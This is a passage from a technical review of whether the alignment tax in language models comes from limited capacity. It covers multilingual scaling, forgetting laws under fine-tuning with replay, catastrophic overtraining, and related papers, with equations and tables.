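The penalty was 83% lower with 32 experts than with one expert. At one model size, three training runs with different random seeds gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. Since the width did not change, crowding in a narrow layer is unlikely to be the main cause of this penalty.

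The improvement may have causes other than more storage. Dag and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the early and late layers of such models tend to send different languages to different experts. Updates for one language would then change fewer of the weights that another uses, reducing gradient conflict even in a network with plenty of unused storage. The training recipe also changed with the number of experts, which could have contributed to the improvement.

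The timing of the penalty from adding languages is fairly consistent with a network gradually running out of capacity. In the largest models, training on 200 languages initially gave a lower loss on 12 of them than training on those 12 alone. This benefit became a penalty as training continued, but the change took about 2.7 times as much compute to appear with 32 experts as with one. The accuracy results were mixed. Extra experts helped the 200-language models more than the 12-language models on a grammar test, but less on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

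### How many dimensions languages need

In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions a model would need to represent many languages perfectly. They required the similarities between concepts to have the same order in every language, every word to be closer to its translations than to any other concept, and different words to be at least a minimum distance apart.

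Their proof gives each concept c a vector z_c of length one and each language ℓ a label vector u_ℓ of length r. The vector for a concept in a given language joins the two end to end and scales the result to length one. The similarity between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is then

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{concept}} + r^2\, s_{\text{label}}}{1 + r^2}$$

where s_concept is the cosine between the two concept vectors and s_label is the cosine between the two language labels. Within one language, s_label is always 1, so adding the label does not change which concepts are most similar. If the labels are close enough together, translations also remain closer than different concepts. The number of labels that fit at a fixed minimum angle grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so L languages require extra dimensions only in proportion to log L. Bafna and colleagues show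 that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

Under the earlier definitions, this suggests that the unavoidable loss from limited width is close to zero, at least for representing shared concepts, though training may not find such an arrangement. Bafna and colleagues trained small models under eight combinations of compute, sampling and evaluation, and four showed the curse. The other four generally kept a large amount of training text for the languages being tested.

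The theorem assumes that all languages have the same concepts, and it does not count the storage needed to connect each word with its concept. That storage grows in proportion to the number of languages. For example, matching 20,000 words to 20,000 concepts takes about 14.3 bits per word, or roughly 290,000 bits for each language. A network could therefore have enough dimensions for thousands of languages but too little storage to match their words to concepts.

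### From languages to preferences

Even this simple dictionary holds more information than the preference labels considered earlier, which carry at most 160,000 bits. A real language also includes grammar, spelling, names and facts. A preference objective adds no vocabulary and mostly uses concepts that the model already has, such as politeness and danger, so it should need far less storage than a language.

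The ATLAS law gives a rough estimate of how much a larger demand would hurt performance. Suppose that alignment were as demanding as adding a second language to a monolingual model. The model would need about 18% more parameters to avoid a loss. Without them, it should perform like a model about 15% smaller, so a 1B model would do about as well as an 850M one. That tax would be mild, whereas Bai and colleagues found a severe one in their small models. It is also probably an overestimate, because preferences need less storage than a language.

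Reusing concepts does not guarantee less interference, however. Studies of related languages disagree about whether similarity helps:

- Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script or a language family improved transfer between languages.
- Shaham and colleagues found that similarity made little difference when the focus language had plenty of data.
- Kesen and colleagues found that adding languages in a familiar script harmed the original languages about as much as adding new scripts did.
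- Chang and colleagues found that similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones to a language with plenty of data.

Alignment may also create a conflict that rarely arises between languages. A sentence in Finnish rarely looks like one in English, and translation models usually receive a tag that identifies the target language, so the network can learn different behaviour for different inputs. Preference training, however, often changes the model's response to the same prompt. The new behaviour may need few bits and still disturb the old one, because both depend on the same features and inputs. A chat format that marks the user's turn could help the model keep the two behaviours apart, much as a language tag does.

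These differences affect the relation between demand and model size less than they affect the magnitude of the effect. If the crossover size is proportional to demand, as Shaham and colleagues' result suggests, an objective that needs a hundredth of the storage should stop causing displacement in a model a hundredth of the size. A lack of capacity might then explain a tax in models with a few million parameters, but it would not explain one well in models with several billion.

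The multilingual results also give a reason to distrust an average tax of zero. Dag and colleagues calculated how much extra compute would restore a model's average loss on 50 languages after it expanded to 200. With that compute, 32 of the 50 languages were still worse than before, but gains in the others offset them in the average. Similarly, a large model's average performance could stay the same after alignment while particular skills get worse.

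Most multilingual experiments also train all the languages together instead of in sequence. Foroutan and colleagues tested the effect of order by starting some 3B models on English alone or on four languages and adding the rest later. Each addition raised the loss on the earlier languages, but the loss fell again as training continued on the full mixture, which still contained those languages. The temporary damage was therefore not displacement. Alignment training often doesn't include the old data that allowed this recovery.

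## Whether larger models forget less when fine-tuned

If large models forget less than small ones when new training leaves out the old data, this could make the alignment tax shrink with size, whatever causes the forgetting.

The evidence is mixed. Larger models forgot less in tests of pretrained image networks and of language models with up to about 1.3B parameters, but two comparisons of language models with 3B to 80B parameters found no such trend.

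### A scaling law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41M, 109M, 334M, 665M and 1.27B parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned each model separately on 12 domains, such as GitHub code, Enron emails and Wikipedia. They used five amounts of domain text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five levels of replay, from no pretraining text in the mixture to 5%. They tested every combination, for a total of 1,500 runs.

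During fine-tuning on a small dataset, the loss on unseen text from the new domain first falls, then rises as the model memorises its training examples. Bethune and colleagues took each model at the lowest point of this curve and measured its loss on pretraining text. The following law fits the results:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

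- L_pt⁰ and L_pt are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens available.
- p is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture, and B determines how much that replay helps.
- α and β determine how quickly forgetting falls with model size and rises with the amount of new text. A sets the overall scale.
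- E is a rise in loss that depends on none of these quantities.

The constants differ between domains. For GitHub, α is 0.61, β is 0.33, A is 85, B is 1,512 and E is 0.05. With 30 million tokens of code and no replay, the size-dependent term for the 41M model is

$$85 \times \frac{(3\times10^{7})^{0.33}}{(4.1\times10^{7})^{0.61}} \approx 0.57$$

The 1.27B model's loss rises by 0.07. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this means that the model gives the correct next token about 7% less probability than before, on a geometric average. A rise of 0.57 means about 43% less.

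The table gives the same term for all five sizes, as calculated from the law.

| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 0.566 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| 109M | 0.312 | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| 334M | 0.158 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 665M | 0.104 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 1.27B | 0.070 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

α is positive in all 12 domains, ranging from 0.32 to 0.81, so the fitted term always falls with size. But the domain matters greatly too. With 30 million tokens and no replay, the term for the 41M model is about 1.76 for maths problems and only 0.12 for Wikipedia, which is much closer to the pretraining text.

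The law's average error is 0.49% of the whole pretraining loss. Most of that loss was there before fine-tuning, and the formula takes it as an input, so the percentage error in the predicted rise in loss must be larger.

### What replay implies about capacity

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models must divide their capacity between the old and new tasks, while larger ones can learn a new task and keep most of what they knew. They interpret the factor 1 + Bp similarly, as a share of the parameters reserved for pretraining text and used very efficiently.

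Spare capacity is a more plausible explanation here than it was for preference labels. If models store 2 bits per parameter and new text contains about 1 bit per token, 30 million tokens would fill about 37% of the 41M model's capacity and about 1% of the 1.27B model's.

However, the effect of replay suggests that most of the forgetting was avoidable. With 1% replay, 1 + Bp is about 16, so a 41M model forgets about as much as a 661M model would without replay. Replay adds no parameters, and it barely changed the lowest loss that models reached on the new domain. The 41M model can therefore do much better on the old task while doing about as well on the new one. By the fitted law, at least 0.46 of the 0.57 rise in its loss on the old task was avoidable.

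In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best loss on the new domain. Even the smallest model was pretrained on 5.1 billion tokens, so it could hardly have relearned everything from 600,000. More likely, the replayed text kept the updates from causing forgetting.

Forgetting also doesn't vary with the amount of new text as a storage limit would predict. Cutting the GitHub data from 30 million to 300,000 tokens reduces the storage demand a hundredfold, to less than 0.4% of the 41M model's capacity, but the size-dependent term falls only from 0.57 to 0.12. According to the law, a model needs about 12 times as many parameters to learn from 100 times as much code without forgetting more, whereas the crossover formula would require 100 times as many.

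Capacity may still play a limited role. With 1% replay, the term is still eight times as large in the 41M model as in the 1.27B one. But this ratio follows from the law's assumption that replay helps every model size by the same factor, and both values are much smaller than they are without replay.

Training settings also varied with size. The peak learning rate in pretraining was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. Fine-tuning used one-thirtieth of the peak, so the learning rate for the smaller models was more than three times that for the larger ones. The smallest model was also pretrained on about 124 tokens per parameter, compared with 79 for the largest.

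The learning rates probably don't explain the whole trend. Bethune and colleagues fitted the law to only the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, and predicted the loss of the two larger models with an average error of 0.83%. But if the pretraining loss is around 3, that error is about 0.025, which is large compared with the 0.07 predicted for the largest model.

Bethune and colleagues attribute the constant E, which is about 0.05 in every domain, to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher, constant one undid some of the benefit. This would happen even if the model trained only on more pretraining text. With 1% replay, E is larger than the size-dependent term in every model above about 140M parameters, so most of the small loss that remains in those models seems to come from optimisation rather than limited capacity.

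### Pretrained image networks

In an earlier, widely cited study of image recognition, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained networks on 14 million labelled images. They then trained each network on five image classes (task A), followed by another five (task B).

Their comparison accounted for how much each network learned. They trained on task B at several learning rates and recorded accuracy on both tasks throughout, which gave each network's best accuracy on task B at any given accuracy on task A. Larger networks had better trade-offs. Among vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models, one with 5.7M parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on task A, and one with 86.7M lost less than 0.5%.

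Ramasesh and colleagues also trained ResNets, an older type of image network, without pretraining. These forgot more than pretrained ResNets that started with the same accuracy on task A, and the larger networks without pretraining forgot no less than the smaller ones. This is hard to explain by spare capacity, because a pretrained network has to store what it learned from millions of images as well as task A, and so should have less room left for task B. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting, although it should have used up more capacity.

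A pretrained network may forget less because it already has useful features and needs to change less. The pretrained networks needed at most 500 steps per task, while those without pretraining trained for 15,000 and so had many more steps in which to overwrite task A.

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that representations of different classes become more orthogonal, or closer to right angles, as pretrained networks grow. To measure this, they collected the vectors that a late layer produces for images from two classes, A and B, in matrices f_A and f_B. With G_AB = f_A f_Bᵀ holding every inner product between them, the overlap is

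$$S_{AB} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_{AB}G_{AB}^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_{AA}G_{AA}^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(G_{BB}G_{BB}^{\top})}}$$

The overlap between two classes is 0 when every vector for one is at right angles to every vector for the other. Overlap fell with size in pretrained networks but showed no clear trend in ResNets without pretraining. In a ResNet with 42.5M parameters, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it.

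Those two networks had the same width, so the difference came from training, not from the number of dimensions available. The evidence that overlap causes forgetting is also only correlational. Earlier work by Ramasesh and others found that forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap, so less overlap may not always mean less forgetting.

The networks learned Task A after pretraining, but the alignment tax is a loss of pretrained skills, so a less prominent result in the same paper is more relevant. Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy on the pretraining task before and after fine-tuning on either CIFAR-10 (images of everyday objects and animals) or SVHN (images of house numbers). The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for some of the networks.

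| Network | Parameters | Before | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle transformer | 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

Larger transformers forgot less. After training on house numbers, the smallest kept 3% of its original accuracy, the middle one 21%, and the largest 63%. But parameter count alone was a poor predictor of how much a network would forget. The largest ResNet had three times as many parameters as the middle transformer, yet it kept less than 1% of its original accuracy.

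Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57M to 8.6B parameters, training them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on the two improved with model size. However, larger models usually predict both kinds of text better anyway, so this result does not establish that they forgot less.

### Width and the amount of change

Larger networks may forget less because training changes their internal features less, rather than because they have more spare capacity. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reported that increasing width reduced forgetting even without pretraining. Wenger and others later found that this benefit disappeared with longer training.

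*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this conflict. Under a common way of scaling a network's initial weights and learning rate, wider networks change their features less as they learn, which is called lazy training. Under another scheme, the maximal update parameterisation, features change by a similar amount at every width.

Graldi and colleagues trained image networks of different widths on a sequence of tasks under both schemes. Wider networks forgot less under the common scheme, but width did not reduce forgetting when the features kept changing. The wider networks had extra parameters under both schemes, so extra capacity alone did not reduce forgetting. The explanation also fits Wenger's result, because longer training gives the features of a wide network more time to change.

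These networks were small and had no pretraining, so the result may not carry over to language models. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes another possible factor from earlier research, which is that pretrained weights tend to lie in flatter regions of the loss, where a change of a given size should do less damage.

### Larger language models without a clear size effect

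In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the advantage of size holds in modern language models. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on chemistry questions, then tested older skills such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. They trained with many hyperparameter settings and kept the models close to the best trade-off between new and old tasks.

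The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off was the same. At every size, supervised fine-tuning reached high accuracy on chemistry only with a substantial loss of older skills. Because the comparison uses the best trade-offs, poor settings at one size are less likely to have distorted the result. However, the comparison covers only one new task, and the largest model had less than five times as many parameters as the smallest.

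The same paper gives good evidence that the loss was avoidable. The 3B model could learn the chemistry task by reinforcement learning with almost no loss of older skills, much as Zhu and colleagues' 1.5B model learned several tasks in sequence. The 3B model therefore evidently had enough capacity for the new task and the older skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this by

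$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where x is a prompt from the new task τ, π₀ is the original model and π is the fine-tuned one. In a small image network, this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of the image network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing answers. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They leave open why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, and list capacity limits as one possible reason. But the network could reach the same accuracy with different amounts of forgetting, so a fixed capacity could not be the whole explanation.

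*CapTrack* covers a wider range of sizes. It fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, from 4B to 80B parameters, on legal or medical data, and measured percentage changes on 28 benchmarks. Overall, forgetting showed no consistent trend with size, but there were exceptions besides citation. Forgetting in maths was worst in small and medium models, and some behavioural changes, such as refusing to attempt incomplete questions, also mainly affected them.

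The training method made a more consistent difference. *CapTrack* compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The average loss was about 12.7% under supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% under DPO, with the amount of data, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size matched.

The size comparison is partly confounded by model family. The large group contained a Qwen and a Llama model, while the small group contained a Qwen and a Gemma model, and these families forgot differently. For example, supervised fine-tuning on legal data reduced scores for knowledge and basic skills by 11.3% in Gemma models and 4.3% in Llama models, while scores for Qwen models stayed stable.

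The models also learned different amounts from the same training. Supervised fine-tuning improved the 8B Llama's score on a legal benchmark by 9.6% but didn't change the 70B Llama's score. The larger model may have had less to learn, or the fixed learning rate may have been too low to change it much. If it learned less, we would expect it to forget less too, which makes the lack of a consistent trend with size more surprising.

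Luo and others may have found the opposite trend. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* summarises their work as finding that forgetting grew with model size, but Shenfeld and colleagues cite it as evidence that forgetting shrinks. Such comparisons can depend on how forgetting is measured. A large model that falls from 60% to 50% loses more points than a small one that falls from 30% to 24%, but a smaller share of its original score.

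### Reconciling the results

The studies held different things constant as model size changed.

| Study | Models | Held constant across sizes | Effect of size on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Language, 41M–1.27B | New data and the rule for when to stop | Falls smoothly |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Image, 5.7M–86.7M | Tasks, with several learning rates compared | Falls, but only after pretraining |
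| Graldi and colleagues | Image, varied width | Amount of feature change, in one scheme | No reduction with width in that scheme |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Language, 3B–14B | New task, with the best trade-offs compared | None found |
| *CapTrack* | Language, 4B–80B | New data, learning rate and one pass through the data | No consistent trend |

The range of sizes might explain some of the disagreement. If the GitHub law held for larger models, the size-dependent term without replay would be about 0.04 at 3B parameters and 0.02 at 14B, a difference that benchmarks could easily miss. But all of these models would then forget little, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found substantial losses even at 14B. Higher learning rates might have caused some of those losses. Shenfeld and colleagues used rates as high as 0.00009 for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.00001 for Bethune and colleagues'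 largest models.

Half of the supervised fine-tuning data in *CapTrack* was general instruction data meant to preserve old skills, and this replay could have hidden an effect of model size on forgetting. According to Bethune and colleagues' law, far less replay than this removes most of the difference between sizes. But when *CapTrack* fine-tuned medium-sized models without the general data, they forgot more of some skills and less of others. General instruction data may not protect a model's skills as well as its own pretraining text does.

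The studies also measured different kinds of forgetting. Bethune and colleagues measured how well a model still predicts ordinary text, while *CapTrack* included habits such as the length and formatting of answers, which can change without the model losing knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) separated behaviour from ability by pretraining small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuning them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules deteriorated only after much longer training. A short fine-tuning run could therefore lower a score without displacing the skill behind it.

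This would not explain everything in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, because supervised fine-tuning changed more than the model's habits. The researchers compared how models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after learning a new task, using a similarity score whose maximum is 1. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although both models had reached similar accuracy on the task.

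Differences in how much fine-tuning changed the models are probably the best candidate explanation for the conflicting results. Larger models would forget less where they need to change less to learn the new task, but size would make little difference where the training data move every model equally far from its original answers. None of the studies tested this directly by comparing language models of different sizes that had changed by the same amount.

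Bai and colleagues used no replay and almost no effective KL penalty, so large changes to their models were likely. If replay works as well in RLHF as it did in Bethune and colleagues' experiments, mixing in a little pretraining text might have prevented much of the severe tax in Bai and colleagues' small models, without making them larger.

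## Small models trained close to saturation

Researchers can use up more of a network's capacity without changing its size by pretraining it for longer. If that capacity is finite, a model trained on more text per parameter should have less room left and lose more when it learns something new. This may affect how the alignment tax varies with model size, because developers often pretrain their smallest models on far more text per parameter than their largest.

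### Why small models see so much text

Compute-optimal training, at about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed pretraining budget, but that budget excludes the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, and each token the model later processes takes about 2N. A developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens.

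Sampling many answers from the same model strengthens the case for small models. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a small model succeeds 10% of the time and a larger one 20%. The small model has a 94% chance of solving the problem at least once in 27 attempts, while the larger one has only a 36% chance in two.

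*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared real models in this way, with equal budgets for training and for use. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, a 37M model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter scored 49.9% with 27 attempts, while a 455M model trained on about 21 tokens per parameter scored 27.3% with two. Overtraining was still better after fine-tuning, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat.

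Released models have also moved toward more training tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives a ratio of about 22 for Meta's LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, and about 889 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent ones have about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio.

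The ratio of tokens to parameters also tends to differ within a model family. If a developer trains a 1B and a 70B model on the same 10 trillion tokens, the 1B model gets 10,000 tokens per parameter and the 70B model gets about 143. The crossover formula given earlier assumed that pretraining fills the same fraction of capacity at every size. If it fills a larger fraction in small models, they have less room both because they are smaller and because more of their capacity is used. A tax that shrinks with size may then partly reflect the amount of text per parameter. For example, if Bai and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same amount of text, the 13M model had 4,000 times as many tokens per parameter as the 52B one.

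The spare-capacity hypothesis predicts that, for a model of fixed size, longer pretraining increases the loss that no change of training method can remove. If long pretraining instead only makes the network fragile, gentler training should be able to prevent the damage.

### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. They took six of the checkpoints released by OLMo-1B's developers, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a preference dataset from Bai and colleagues. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to instructions with those of a reference model.

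The base model improved throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a test of school science. Overall, it was no better than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Because the base model's ARC score rose between the 2.3 and 3 trillion token checkpoints, the alignment tax on ARC grew by more than the fine-tuned model's 2% drop.

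Springer and colleagues, however, discarded the rejected answers and trained the model to imitate the preferred ones, rather than using RLHF. Such demonstrations carry far more information than preference labels. The checkpoints also came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text seen. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confound.

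They did not see catastrophic overtraining in 7B models with up to 3 trillion tokens. This looks like evidence that size protects a model, but the two sizes were at very different stages of overtraining:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Further pretraining had harmed the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.3 trillion | About 2,300 | No |
| 1B | 3 trillion | About 3,000 | Yes |
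| 7B | 3 trillion | About 430 | No |

The 1B model reached 430 tokens per parameter after only 0.43 trillion tokens, well before the point where Springer and colleagues put the threshold for harm, at about 2.5 trillion. If the harm began at the same number of tokens per parameter in a 7B model, it would appear at about 17.5 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as the 7B models had seen. The comparison therefore can't show whether size protected the 7B models or they hadn't been trained for long enough.

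The threshold probably isn't a fixed ratio. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained 1B models from scratch and let the learning rate decay fully in each run, which avoids the confound of intermediate checkpoints. They then trained the models further on maths text and worked solutions, and with reinforcement learning. When pretraining went from 160 to 320 billion tokens, accuracy on tasks outside maths fell from 31.6% to 29.9% with a majority vote over 16 answers, but hardly changed with a single answer. The drop is small, but it appeared at a far lower ratio than in OLMo-1B. This may be because the later training included 50 billion tokens of extra text and so changed the models much more than OLMo-1B's did.

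### Sensitivity when there is nothing to learn

Springer and colleagues also pretrained their own models on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. These models had 15M, 30M and 90M parameters, excluding the vocabulary table. The 30M model was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. Every run ended with a learning rate of zero.

Before fine-tuning these models, they added random noise to the weights:

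$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here θ is the pretrained weights and γ sets the strength of the noise. Σ scales the noise in each layer to the size of the weights before pretraining, so models with short and long pretraining were disturbed equally. The same noise damaged predictions on web text more the longer the model had trained, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so even the noisy model got better with more pretraining. Eventually sensitivity grew faster, and the noisy model got worse. This happened earlier in pretraining when the noise was stronger.

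Random noise contains no new task, so nothing competes with the old skills for storage, and displacement, as defined here, cannot explain this damage. Saturation could still be an indirect cause, since a fuller network might be more fragile because it has less redundancy. But the noise experiment shows that longer pretraining can make a model lose more even when nothing new replaces what it lost.

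Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Springer and colleagues found that the learning rate largely determined how far the weights moved, however long pretraining had lasted. At a fixed learning rate, models pretrained for longer lost steadily more of their skill at predicting web text. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task sometimes prevented this. But on maths, code and two classification tasks, the model eventually got worse at web text, and on two classification tasks it got worse at the new task itself. Lower learning rates could delay the damage to old skills, but the models then learned the new task less well.

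A small mathematical model shows how sensitivity can grow in a network that has all the capacity it needs. Springer and colleagues analysed two d × d weight matrices whose product has to match a target matrix. Training learns the target's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ_n lowers the loss by σ_n². But if noise of variance γ² then hits both matrices, the new feature also amplifies the noise, which adds 2dγ²σ_n to the expected loss. In the idealised case, where each feature is either fully learned or absent, the net change is

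$$\Delta L = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.5 and the features have strengths 2, 1 and 0.4. Learning the first two lowers the noisy model's loss by 3 and 0.5 respectively, but learning the third raises it by 0.04. Pretraining past the second feature therefore makes the noisy model worse, even though the network has enough capacity to match the target exactly without noise. The loss rises because learning the weakest feature adds more error from noise than it removes from the fit to the target.

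Springer and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning eventually causes the same harm if the new task is different enough and no penalty keeps the model near its starting point. However, their new task requires different outputs for the same inputs, with nothing to tell the two tasks apart, so no network could do both, whatever its capacity. This might describe a preference objective that changes the answer to an identical prompt, but not learning to refuse dangerous requests while still solving algebra problems.

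*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to sharpness, which rises as the learning rate decays during pretraining.

### Was OLMo-1B full?

If OLMo-1B had run out of room at 3 trillion tokens, a different way of fine-tuning it should not have helped much. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tested this by repeating Springer and colleagues' experiment with a gradual change of objective:

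$$J_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{pretraining}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{new}}$$

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning, so the pretraining objective fades out gradually. Patil and colleagues used Anthropic-HH and Tulu, a collection of instructions and answers, to compare this schedule with ordinary fine-tuning and constant replay.

Ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results from later checkpoints. With the gradual change, performance held steady or rose with longer pretraining, and the best result on Tulu came from the final checkpoint. Constant replay also reduced the harm. Neither method adds parameters, which means that much of the loss Springer and colleagues found in this model was avoidable without enlarging it. The experiment covers three learning rates and one model size, but it uses the same network in which Springer and colleagues found the harm on both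 datasets.

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained four checkpoints of OLMo-1B on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with passages about invented people and things mixed in. They measured how much better the model predicted the invented facts and how much its average score on six standard tests had fallen. The table gives both changes as percentages of the starting value, for two learning rates.

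| Pretraining tokens | Forgetting at 0.0004 | Learning at 0.0004 | Forgetting at 0.0001 | Learning at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 10.5 | 25.2 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 trillion | 12.9 | 24.8 | 3.2 | 23.0 |
| 2.3 trillion | 17.0 | 21.4 | 4.6 | 23.7 |
| 3.1 trillion | 19.5 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 22.6 |

At the higher rate, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more, as we would expect of a network nearing capacity. But at the lower rate, the last checkpoint forgot less than half as much as it did at the higher rate, and it learned more. Most of its forgetting at the higher rate was therefore not necessary to learn the new facts. Forgetting still tripled between the first and last checkpoints at the lower rate, which either saturation or growing fragility could explain.

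Forgetting also grew with pretraining in a 7B model, despite its larger size. This is compatible with the 7B result of Springer and colleagues, who compared final scores. A model can forget more and still finish with a higher score if its base version has improved by more than the extra forgetting.

Kim and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves unused room. A feed-forward layer stores a large set of vectors, multiplies each by a coefficient that depends on the input, and adds up the results. If p_i is vector i's share of the average coefficients, the layer's knowledge entropy is

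$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is highest when the layer uses all its vectors equally, and it declined throughout pretraining. Training changes a vector in proportion to its coefficient, so new material mostly overwrites the vectors the model already uses most.

To test this, Kim and colleagues took the final checkpoint and boosted the less active half of the vectors before training it on the new material. The model then learned more and forgot less, so it apparently had spare capacity that ordinary training did not use well. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Knowledge entropy fell by less than 1% over the period studied, which seems a small change to explain a near doubling of forgetting. The boost also changes the size of the updates. And the boosted model still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

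### Filling a 6M-parameter model

The most direct test of the spare-capacity explanation comes from much smaller models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, first looked for a training method that prevents almost all forgetting, then asked when it fails. If a model still loses old skills despite strong protection against forgetting, lack of capacity is a more plausible reason.

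Their method penalises changes in the model's predictions on replay text:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where L_new is the loss on the new task, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, π is the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence has the original model first, so π loses most when it assigns a low probability to text that π₀ would often produce.

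The replay text can come from the model itself. Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate its training text, so text sampled from the frozen copy resembles it. In one demonstration, a 2M model learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. It lost each task as it learned the next under ordinary training, but kept all of them with self-generated examples of the earlier tasks. A 205M model also forgot very little with the penalty when it moved from general web text to maths, and its own samples worked as well as real pretraining text.

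To test the capacity explanation, Marek and colleagues pretrained two 6M-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million tokens) and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the penalty on self-generated text. Ratios like the second occur in practice, since developers train some models meant to be cheap to run on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

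The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ shifted the balance between the two languages but did not remove the trade-off.

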